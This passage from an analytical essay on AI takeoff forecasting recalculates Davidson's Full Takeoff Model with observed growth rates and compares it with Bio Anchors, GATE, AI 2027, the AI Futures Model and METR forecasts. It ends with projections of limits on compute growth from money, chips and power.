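2. That leaves 1.7 OOMs, which take another 4.3 years at 0.4 OOM a year.

The total is 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight. A quicker way to get the same figure is to subtract the one OOM that the rising share contributes. Everything else then has to supply the other three OOMs at 0.4 per year, which takes 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years.

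The shortcut helps resolve an inconsistency in Davidson's summary, which equates the share roughly tripling each year with a growth rate of 72%. All the growth rates in the summary are instantaneous, and an instantaneous rate of 72% is only about a doubling each year. Tripling would be 110%, or 0.48 OOM a year. The first phase's total of 0.7 OOM a year fits the 72% figure.

The mistake barely affects the result. If the share tripled every year, the first phase would run at 0.88 OOM a year and last 2.1 years, covering 1.8 OOMs. The remaining 2.2 OOMs would take 5.4 years, so the total would still be 7.5 years. The rise in the share adds the same one OOM however fast it happens. Its speed matters slightly for narrow gaps, which developers can cross before the share reaches its limit. A gap of two OOMs takes 2.8 years if the share grows 72% a year and 2.5 years if it triples.

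The length of takeoff depends much more on how far the largest training run's share of the world's chips can still grow than on how fast it grows. If the share can't grow, crossing a four-OOM gap would take ten years. Each OOM by which it can grow shortens that by up to two and a half years. Davidson therefore expects a faster takeoff if fully capable AI turns out to be easy to build, because takeoff would then begin while the largest run still used a tiny share of the world's chips, and the gap would probably be narrower too.

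### Why the full simulation gives twelve years

The Full Takeoff Model replaces these fixed rates with a simulation of the economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three core production functions, which cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function calculates output from labour, capital and effective compute. At every time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, works out what share of tasks AI could do, and updates chips, algorithms and spending for the next step.

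With Davidson's best-guess inputs and no AI automation, takeoff lasts about twelve years. Davidson puts the extra four years down to bottlenecks and complications that the simple model ignores. Several features of the simulation work in that direction:

- Better chip designs take time to reach the market, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade their factories or build new ones.
- Chips bought this year add to a stock that already exists, so higher spending raises the world's computing power gradually.
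- Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress.
- Wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, which is before takeoff begins. Developers have therefore used up some of the room for raising the share of chips by the time AI reaches 20%.

The last of these could be a large part of the explanation. In the simulation, AI that can do 6% of tasks needs about 1.3 OOMs less effective compute than AI that can do 20%. At 0.7 OOM a year, developers would add that much in about two years, and the share of tasks AI can do would more than triple.

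Crossing four OOMs in twelve years is an average of 0.33 OOM a year. That is almost exactly the sum of the first three rates in the table at their starting values, as if the rising share and the speed-up in chip research had added nothing. The match may be a coincidence, since the simulation includes many other factors. Still, twelve years is a better summary of what Davidson's 2023 inputs imply than eight, because chip production does face delays and researchers do duplicate work.

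### How automation shortens it to five years, or three

When Davidson adds AI automation and changes nothing else, takeoff shortens from twelve years to about five. Once AI can do some research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. If AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), and by up to 1/(1 − x)^3 if there is plenty of AI labour. The exponent of three reflects Davidson's guess about how severely the remaining human tasks limit output. Automating 20% of tasks therefore raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half raises it by a factor of 2 to 8.

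A rough calculation shows why the saving is so large. Suppose AI's share of tasks, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% as developers cross the gap, and progress speeds up by only the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x). Each step then takes 1 − x times as long as it would have taken people alone. This multiplier falls from 0.8 to 0 and averages 0.4, so twelve years shrinks to 4.8. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns to research and the faster economic growth that would pay for bigger training runs, so its close agreement with the simulation is partly luck.

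Most of the time saved is in the second half of the gap. In the same rough calculation, the first half takes 3.6 years instead of six, and the second half takes 1.2 instead of six. Davidson's simulations show a similar pattern. Ten years before full automation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.9 years in the median case. Five years before, it doubles every 2.4 years, and two years before, every 1.2 years. In the final year, the doubling time is 0.2 years. People therefore drive most of the progress until a few years before full automation, even in a model where automation eventually takes over.

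Davidson's best-known figure, a median takeoff of about three years, comes from a third calculation. It is a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random between conservative and aggressive values. Two things make its median shorter than the best-guess result of five years:

- Davidson rejects combinations of inputs that imply AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This rules out wide gaps when the compute needed for full automation is low, and lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs. Median takeoff falls to about four years.
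- Some runs make AI research easier to automate than other work. AI may then be doing much of the research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, which brings the median down to about three years.

Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

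| Calculation | AI automation | Gap (OOMs) | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | No | 4 | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, best guess | No | 4 | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, best guess | Yes | 4 | 5 years |
| Monte Carlo median | Yes | 3.3 | 3 years |

The three-year figure is not directly comparable to the eight- and twelve-year figures, because it includes the effect of automation and covers a narrower gap. At 0.33 OOM a year, human investment alone would take about ten years to cross 3.3 OOMs.

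### The same sum with observed growth rates

Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI published the estimates that follow. They come from putting observed growth rates into Davidson's formula.

| OOM per year | Davidson's assumption | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.41, later 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Price-performance | 0.10, rising | 0.17 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.14 | about 0.45 |
| Total | about 0.7, later 0.4 | about 1.15 |

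The observed rates for spending and price-performance come from Epoch AI's trends. Together they match the measured growth in training compute of 0.7 OOM a year. The figure for algorithms is near the bottom of the plausible range of 0.4 to 0.8 and close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023. AI did little AI research in those years, so the figure is suitable for a human-only calculation.

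If effective compute grows by 1.15 OOMs a year, developers would cross a four-OOM gap in 3.5 years. About two thirds of the difference from Davidson's first phase comes from algorithms. They have improved about three times as fast, in OOMs, as Davidson assumed they would after wake-up.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by only 0.40 OOM a year, so training compute might not keep growing at 0.7 OOM a year. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, effective compute would grow by 0.85 OOM a year and takeoff would last 4.7 years. Even 0.40 OOM a year is faster than Davidson expected. In the simple model, the world's computing power initially grows by only 0.2 OOM a year, from higher spending and better chips combined.

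The next table shows how long takeoff would last at three growth rates. The slow rate is the one in Davidson's second phase, when the share of chips has stopped rising. At the supply-limited rate, training compute grows only as fast as chip sales.

| Gap | Slow (0.4 OOM a year) | Supply-limited (0.85) | Recent (1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 OOMs | 5 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
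| 4 OOMs | 10 years | 4.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 8 OOMs | 20 years | 9.4 years | 7.0 years |

The size of the gap affects the length of takeoff more than the growth rate does. Switching from the slow growth rate to the recent one shortens takeoff by a factor of about three, but plausible gaps differ by a factor of eight.

The length of takeoff also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. If efficiency grows by 0.8 OOM a year, a four-OOM gap takes 2.7 years to cross at the recent growth rate of training compute and 3.3 years at the supply-limited rate. But some algorithmic gains may appear only as training runs get larger, and those would slow down along with training compute. If half of the 0.45 OOM annual gain depends on scale, the supply-limited takeoff lasts 5.3 years instead of 4.7.

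For a four-OOM gap, the recent growth rate could plausibly last the whole takeoff. Grok 4 used about 0.4% of the computing the world's AI chips could have done in 2025, and in the Full Takeoff Model the share rises to about 10% within a few years of wake-up. A 10% limit would leave 1.4 OOMs of room from Grok 4, or about one OOM by late 2026 if the largest run has stayed on trend. If the largest run grows at 0.7 OOM a year instead of 0.4, it uses up 0.3 OOM of room each year, so one OOM lasts a little over three years. For an eight-OOM gap, the room would run out less than halfway through, and takeoff would last about 8.2 years instead of 7.0. The 10% limit is a guess, though, and a company that needs its chips to serve customers might stop well short.

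At recent rates, human investment alone gives a takeoff about as short as Davidson's median with automation included. Whether takeoff lasts 3.5 years or 12 would matter a great deal. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a faster takeoff leaves safety researchers less time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also leaves less time for progress to spread around the world, so a single developer is more likely to gain a decisive lead.

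### Does the model describe the real world?

One weakness of the model is that it assumes how fast investment grows. Davidson does not calculate what companies would spend to maximise profits, and describes the growth rates before and after wake-up as "hacky assumptions". The wake-up threshold already looks too high. Automating 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year, far more than AI companies earn, yet spending on the largest training runs has been growing faster than Davidson expected even after wake-up. Earlier investment brings takeoff forward, but may also make it slower once it starts, because developers will already be using more of the available chips.

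The simulation also makes an assumption about the path of automation. It sets the compute needed for the easiest tasks from the size of the gap between 20% and 100%. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute, and leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, the simulation makes tasks below 20% easier. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, although the forecaster hasn't changed their view of the easy tasks. One defense of this shortcut is that if the tasks above 20% are spread out, those below it probably are too. But the link makes little sense if the last tasks are thought to be hard for a special reason, such as needing a different kind of training. The simple model avoids the problem because it uses only the gap.

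*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to multiplying hardware by software. The reviewer's example is the Transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows in proportion to compute to the power of 0.18. Between 10^24 FLOP and 10^36 FLOP, that advantage grows by a factor of about 150, which a fixed estimate of algorithmic efficiency would miss. Three such breakthroughs would together add a factor of several million.

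The correction is much smaller during takeoff. At recent rates, training compute grows by about 2.4 OOMs while developers cross a four-OOM gap in effective compute. One improvement of this kind would therefore add about 0.4 OOM and shorten takeoff by roughly a tenth. This may overstate the effect, because observed rates of algorithmic progress already include some such gains.

The reviewer's worry about deployment delays matters less when only people do the research. Explosive growth in the full simulation requires AI researchers to start using each new system almost immediately. The reviewer finds it plausible that the delay would shrink towards zero, but wants Davidson to state that assumption and argue for it. Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and fewer distrustful customers than other uses of AI. In the baseline, people do all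 the research, so a delay in using AI there has no effect. Delays in selling AI to customers could still reduce the money available for the next training run.

Davidson adjusted the Monte Carlo results for what the model leaves out to produce a personal forecast. The adjustments made takeoff about 30% longer, to account for delays in using AI in research, the time people need to move to new tasks, and the work of gathering data. They also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Data gathering and sudden jumps would also affect a takeoff driven only by human investment. The reviewer puts more weight on jumps, and wouldn't be shocked if a new prompting method or architecture completed the transition within a few years. Without such a jump, the reviewer thinks takeoff could be slower than the model predicts,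 because the gap may be wider than four OOMs.

### Could takeoff last more than ten years?

Davidson argues that takeoff is unlikely to last decades unless fully capable AI is extremely hard to build. AI that can do 20% of tasks would be enormously valuable, so investment would rise quickly, and AI would also speed up research. Effective compute would then grow so fast that developers would probably reach full automation within about ten years.

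The argument is weaker without automation, because Davidson's best guess is then twelve years. At recent growth rates it is strong again, because takeoff would exceed ten years only if the gap were wider than 11.5 OOMs, which is more than Davidson thinks possible. So the conclusion depends on whether investment keeps growing. If AI companies automated a set of easy tasks and then found that they lacked good training data for the rest, investors might lose interest, and takeoff could last decades even if full automation needed fairly little compute. The simulation can't produce this outcome because it has no term for data and doesn't reduce investment in response to disappointing results.

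AI took decades to get from beginner level to beating the best humans at chess, Go and checkers, which also suggests a slow takeoff. Davidson gives several reasons why takeoff in the wider economy might be faster. The range of skill among people who earn a living from a game is much narrower than the range among all players, much of the progress in games came from older methods and smaller budgets, and AI systems did nothing to speed up the research. The last reason doesn't apply when only human investment drives takeoff, because AI doesn't speed up the research in that case either, but the others still do.

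A long takeoff also makes the end of takeoff harder to define, because people will invent more new kinds of work in twelve years than in three. AI could therefore learn to do 100% of the 2020 tasks while people still had jobs that it could not do. A forecaster could include the new tasks in full automation, but would then also need to forecast what they will be and how much compute they will require.

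Other critics have focused on dates, including Trent Kannegieter, whose review gives five independent arguments for later median timelines. Later dates do not necessarily mean a slower takeoff. In the full simulation, if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a narrower gap shortens takeoff but delays full automation, because useful AI arrives later and has less time to speed up research. This trade-off mostly disappears in the human-only version, where a narrower gap shortens takeoff by delaying its start, and the end date hardly moves unless investors also start ramping up spending later.

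### Checking and updating the forecast

The reviewer compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still thought it worth doing as a baseline to test against reality. The reviewer's suggested tests included running the model from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, and identifying surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

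With its original settings, the Full Takeoff Model has effective compute growing at first by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.4 OOMs. The observed rates add up to about 1.15 OOMs a year, or a factor of 14. The model's forecasts of investment and algorithmic progress were therefore far too low. Those forecasts are inputs, so the error doesn't settle whether the model combines them correctly.

One way to update the simulation is to raise its growth rates. With training compute growing four to five times a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows about 12 times a year. If returns to research are 1.25, research input has to grow 2.4 times a year to produce the threefold improvement, whereas Davidson assumed it grew 25% a year. The faster growth moves the simulation's date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

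The second change concerns how far AI has already come. If late-2024 systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP of effective compute instead of 10^36. With both changes, the simulation reaches full automation in late 2028, and the time from 20% to full automation falls from about four years to two or three.

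Human investment drives most of the progress toward full automation in this updated version. The systems of late 2024 had roughly 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the algorithms of 2022, which left them 5.3 OOMs short of full automation. If human investment alone increased effective compute 12-fold each year, it would close that gap in 4.9 years, in late 2029. That is only about a year later than in the simulation that includes AI's help.

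The date depends heavily on the 2.5% figure, which is a guess based on a few benchmarks and surveys. If the 2024 systems could do only 1% of research tasks and full automation is eight OOMs beyond that, human investment alone would reach it in 2032 at the same growth rate. Under a more aggressive version, which assumes that the 2024 systems could do 10% and that 1% and 100% are only 4.5 OOMs apart, AI would do every task by the end of 2026, but AI in December 2026 is not close to that.

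## What do other forecasting models give without AI automation?

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report (2020) is the best-known forecast in which people do all the work of improving AI. It put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Most later models include some AI automation, and forecasters have seldom published results with it switched off. The models' assumptions still show roughly how much people alone would contribute.

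### Bio Anchors has no AI automation

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra first compared AI training with six biological quantities, the "anchors", to get a probability distribution for the training compute that transformative AI would need. Cotra then used existing trends in algorithms, computing prices and willingness to spend to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute. In Cotra's method, AI does not contribute to any of these trends.

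In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This is a slightly lower bar than automating all cognitive tasks, which Davidson assumes takes ten times as much training compute.

The growth assumptions were simple:

- Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year.
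- Algorithmic efficiency also doubles about every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until it reaches about $200 billion, then by only 3% a year, or 0.01 OOM.

Once spending reaches its limit, effective compute therefore grows by 0.25 OOM a year. The faster rate before then can be calculated from Davidson's table comparing the two models. If full automation takes 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Bio Anchors gives 2043 for transformative AI, compared with 2050 for 10^36 FLOP and 2062 for 10^39. Effective compute thus grows by three OOMs from 2043 to 2050, or 0.43 OOM a year, and by another three from 2050 to 2062, or 0.25 OOM a year, so the spending limit seems to take effect around 2050.

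Cotra did not forecast takeoff speed, but at these rates developers would take about nine years to cross a four-OOM gap at the pace before the limit, and about sixteen years at the pace after it. The Full Takeoff Model without automation gives twelve years, which is between the two.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) also extrapolates investment and algorithmic progress. It differs from Bio Anchors mainly in estimating the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of from the brain.

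### Why Bio Anchors' date was too late

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, attributes the late date mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later measured a threefold improvement per year. Cotra's main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, which covered six models from 2012 to 2019. By 2019, matching the 2012 system took 44 times less compute.

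Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than that, because researchers could optimise directly for an image benchmark but had no transformative model to optimise. Building one might also require progress on several partly separate problems. This caution was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Cotra had also warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the forecast that had received the least work.

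A rough calculation shows how much this one input matters. In the middle row of Davidson's table, full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, so transformative AI takes about 10^35. GPT-3's training run in 2020 used 3 × 10^23, which leaves 11.5 OOMs to go. With no AI automation at all, the date depends only on the growth rate:

| Growth assumptions | OOM per year | Date of 10^35 effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|
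| Bio Anchors before the spending limit | 0.43 | 2047 |
| Same, but algorithms improve threefold a year | 0.79 | 2035 |
| Training compute also grows 3.6-fold a year | 1.03 | Late 2031 |

The first date is within three years of the one Bio Anchors gives, so the shortcut is accurate enough for comparing inputs. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for 12 of the roughly 15 years between the first and last rows. Cotra's date was therefore late mostly because people improved algorithms faster than expected. Leaving out AI automation was a much smaller mistake, at least up to early 2026, when Astral Codex Ten judged that AI's self-improvement had barely begun to matter.

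The calculation assumes that 10^35 FLOP is the right requirement and that growth continues at the same pace into the 2030s.

Astral Codex Ten slightly overstates the effect of the new growth rates. Citing John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), the review says they moved the forecast of Davidson's model to 2030. Crox's growth rates, which were deliberately conservative, account only for the move to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement accounts for the rest. The review says the older forecasts assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox says 2.5-fold. The dates in Davidson's table imply about 2.7-fold for Bio Anchors, which is closer to Crox's figure.

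Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Bio Anchors for treating the rate of algorithmic progress and the rate at which computing prices fall as fixed. Cotra gave a wide range for the compute requirement but not for these rates, so the forecast looked more certain than it was. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

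In 2022 Cotra moved the median earlier, to 2040. One of the main reasons was that Cotra had come to think AI would be transformative once it could do most AI research, because progress would then speed up so much. The 2040 forecast therefore partly depends on AI automation, so the original date is the better one for comparing forecasts without it. Davidson gives that date as 2053, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives it as 2050.

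### How many years automation saves

Davidson estimates that help from AI brings full automation forward by about six years compared with Bio Anchors. Faster growth in spending on training runs saves about two more, and other features of the Full Takeoff Model add some time back. The net differences look like this:

| FLOP for full automation | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
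| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

The six-year difference in the middle row happens to equal the effect of automation alone, but it also reflects the columns' different milestones. Bio Anchors' dates are for transformative AI, and the Full Takeoff Model's are for full automation, which comes later. In Bio Anchors, the extra order of magnitude of compute would take another two to four years, so using the same milestone for both would show a larger difference.

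Six years is close to the seven that automation cuts from takeoff in Davidson's best-guess simulation. AI does little research before it can do 20% of tasks, so nearly all the time automation saves is during takeoff rather than before it.

### GATE calculates how much to invest

Cotra and Davidson guessed how fast spending would grow. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, instead calculates the investment that would be best for the economy as a whole. It imagines a planner who decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest, and who wants to maximise the present value of all future consumption. The model has three modules:

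1. The AI development module converts spending on chips, factories, data centres and research into effective compute.
2. The automation module uses the compute available for training and running AI to determine which labour tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for each.
3. The macroeconomic module combines human labour, AI labour and capital to calculate output. The planner reinvests part of it in AI, and the cycle starts again.

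Building up chips and other capital too quickly is costly in the model, and energy can also limit growth.

In GATE, AI speeds up its own development mainly by raising economic output. As AI does more of the world's work, the planner can pay for more chips and research. GATE's overview applies automation to labour tasks across the economy and treats research as something the planner buys. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* instead describes GATE as a model that, like Davidson's, divides AI research into tasks and automates them.

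GATE has no obvious equivalent of the human-investment baseline. Its planner invests in AI because automation will raise output, and it can foresee the future, so it would have no reason to invest if automation were set to zero. In the baseline, people keep investing because they expect AI to be valuable, even though its work adds nothing to growth. GATE also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, whereas Davidson's baseline has the economy growing at about 3% a year.

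GATE's investment path is better evidence of how much spending would be worthwhile than of how much companies will spend. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation requires and counts everyone's benefits from research. Real investors are unsure how much compute automation will take, and competitors capture some of the benefits of their research. GATE has optional features that represent these two problems, and both reduce investment.

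According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with median settings. That date includes the effect of automation on the economy. In *GATE review*, Greenblatt found even the model's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the takeoff Greenblatt considered most likely, and could not tell which settings explained the difference. If AI mostly helps by enlarging the economy, takeoff should be slower than in models where AI does research directly, because turning extra output into chips takes time.

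### AI 2027's human-only years

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for AI 2027 starts with the time humans alone would need to get from each level of AI to the next, then simulates each step with AI speeding up the work by a growing amount.

Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher takes about four years without AI's help and 0.3 years with it. Much of that thirteenfold difference comes from holding computing power and the number of researchers fixed, whereas Davidson's baseline lets both grow.

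The four years can be roughly converted into Davidson's terms. Suppose research input has been tripling each year, so that all past research amounts to eleven months of work at the current level. Four more years at that level would increase cumulative research 5.4-fold. If returns to research are 1, algorithms would also become 5.4 times as efficient, a gain of 0.73 OOM. At the recent growth rate of 1.15 OOMs a year, human investment would raise effective compute by the same amount in less than eight months. With returns between 0.8 and 1.7, matching the gain would take six to thirteen months.

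Compared with this growing baseline, AI shortens the step by a factor of about two to four. The calculation assumes that larger training runs can substitute for better algorithms. They might be unable to if the AI lacks good judgement about which experiments to run and more compute does little to improve that judgement.

### The AI Futures Model automates software research only

The AI Futures Model, which the AI 2027 team released in December 2025, starts from METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* forecasts when the time horizon will be long enough for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. The next milestone is an AI that also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and the last is superintelligence.

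AI speeds up only software research in this model. The forecasters left out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and they take growth in computing power from a separate forecast for the leading project. Switching AI automation off would therefore slow algorithmic progress but leave the growth of compute unchanged. The effect could still be large, because software accounts for most of the progress in most of their simulations. They have not published a date for the case without AI automation alongside their main forecasts.

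With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an automated coder is late 2030, which Lifland adjusts to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and data shortages. Kokotajlo's settings give 2029, which Kokotajlo adjusts to 2030. All four dates include help from AI.

The forecasters' account of why they changed their minds is more useful for the human-only question. With median settings, the AI 2027 model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031. They explain the five years as follows:

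| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | about 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Research also depends on compute for experiments | about 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

Less than half of the revision concerns AI automation. The other changes would delay a human-only forecast as well.

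Part of the two-year change comes from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. In the AI 2027 timelines model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, algorithms would keep improving twice as fast forever. Under the usual law of research returns, the benefit fades as researchers use up the easier ideas. If human research input grows 25% a year and AI suddenly doubles the total, algorithmic progress doubles at first but gradually returns to its old rate, and the project ends up at most 3.1 years ahead of where people alone would have been. If human input triples every year, the lead is never more than eight months. The lead keeps growing only if AI does an increasing share of the work.

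*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, models the opposite extreme from the human-investment baseline. It holds computing power constant and assumes that AI does the research, with AI labour rising in proportion to software quality. Without that labour, nothing would drive progress. In the AI Futures Model, compute keeps growing throughout, and this growth matters even after AI has replaced human researchers. In the median case, improvements in research taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last.

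### Forecasts from time horizons

The simplest human-only forecast extends METR's time-horizon trend at a constant rate. It doesn't require separate figures for spending or algorithms, but it assumes that both continue to grow as they did when the trend was measured. If AI was already helping with AI research during that period, the forecast includes some of the effect.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the causes explicit with two equations:

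time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

growth of algorithmic efficiency ∝ efficiency^(−β) × (experiment compute)^λ

F can be almost any smooth function. Neither equation has a term for AI labour, so the model is a baseline without automation. The model has no term for human researchers either. All algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, so a company could not speed it up by hiring more people, unlike in Davidson's model. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. For example, if λ/β is 0.6 and both kinds of compute grow by 0.7 OOM a year, algorithms add about 0.4 OOM a year and effective compute grows by about 1.1.

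METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models AI labour as a fraction f of research tasks that are automated. This makes the work 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is the smallest speed-up in Davidson's simulation. Setting f to zero removes AI labour and leaves only people. The 2032 date in the title includes the speed-up from automation, and automation never reaches 100% in the model.

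Time-horizon forecasts also depend heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, a question separate from AI automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that it is, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing the parameter for this in the AI Futures Model can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other settings, steady exponential growth in the horizon delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the recent doubling time of about four months continues, it arrives in 2030 instead.

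Forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wonders whether one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those two horizons differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take 3.4 years at one doubling every four months.

### Different milestones and real disagreements

| Model | Milestone | Source of growth | AI automation | Result |
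|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Economic growth ten times faster | 0.43 OOM a year, later 0.25 | None | About 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Rising human investment, about 0.33 OOM a year | Switched off | 12 years |
| Simple model with recent growth | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 1.15 OOMs a year | None | 3.5 years |
| *GATE* | Artificial general intelligence | Investment chosen by a planner | Across the economy | 2034 |
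| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | Software research with fixed staff and compute | None in the baseline | 4 years |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coder | Growing compute, staff and AI help | Software research | 2029 or 2030 |
| METR | 99% of AI research automated | Growing compute and AI help | Software research | About 2032 |

Some of these results differ because they are forecasts of different things. An automated coder could arrive years before AI that can do every cognitive task, so the AI Futures Model's early date does not contradict GATE's later one. AI 2027's four-year estimate covers much less progress than Davidson's twelve-year one. It looks long because it assumes that compute and staff stay fixed.

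The twelve-year and 3.5-year estimates use the same milestones and the same gap between them, so they differ because they assume different growth rates. The evidence favours the faster rate, at least for the recent past. Forecasters also disagree about how much compute full automation needs, and the evidence on that is much weaker. Davidson's original best guess was 10^36 FLOP, but *Takeoff speeds update* puts it at about 2 × 10^32, based on a guess about what AI could do in 2024. Growing from the lower figure to the higher one would take almost nine years at Bio Anchors' earlier growth rate, or a little over three at 1.15 OOMs a year.

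## How long can human investment keep growing, and what happens when it slows?

Training compute could keep growing at close to its recent pace until about 2029 or 2030. By then the largest training run will probably need so many of the world's AI chips that it can grow only as fast as the supply, which means roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times a year instead of five. Other limits could slow growth sooner:

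| Limit | When it would slow training compute |
|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Already scarce, with new factories due from 2028 |
| Money | From 2027, if hyperscalers' spending levels off as analysts expect |
| Length of training runs | About 2027 |
| Power and data centre construction | About 2028, judging by known plans |
| Training data | 2028 at the earliest |
| The largest run's share of the world's chips | 2029 to 2031 |

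These dates come from trends and company plans, and any of them could be wrong by a year or two.

### Money

Five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output.

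The hyperscalers can no longer pay for this growth out of what they earn. Epoch AI found that their capital spending had grown about 70% a year since GPT-4, while their operating cash flow had grown 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's already had, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. All five are still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But to keep raising investment, they have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares. They had raised $255 billion by June 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

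If hyperscalers' capital spending kept growing 70% a year, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030, or around 5% of world output. Analysts expect it to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay roughly flat until 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Such forecasts have been much too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

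Even with flat spending, the world's computing power would keep growing, because each year's chips are better and add to those already running. The next table gives a rough projection, assuming that all chip purchases rise and fall with hyperscalers' spending, price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, and nobody retires old chips.

| Year | Hyperscalers' spending | Chips sold (million H100-equivalents) | Total at year end | Growth of total |
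|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 37 | 57 | 2.9× |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 78 | 135 | 2.4× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 127 | 262 | 1.9× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 173 | 435 | 1.7× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 282 | 717 | 1.6× |

AI developers also need money, mostly to rent computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's borrowing is a useful test of how far investors will go. When the company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of subsequent debt for the programme. Broadcom or Google backs most of this debt and would cover part of the losses if the tenant stopped paying. Lenders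 also provided $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

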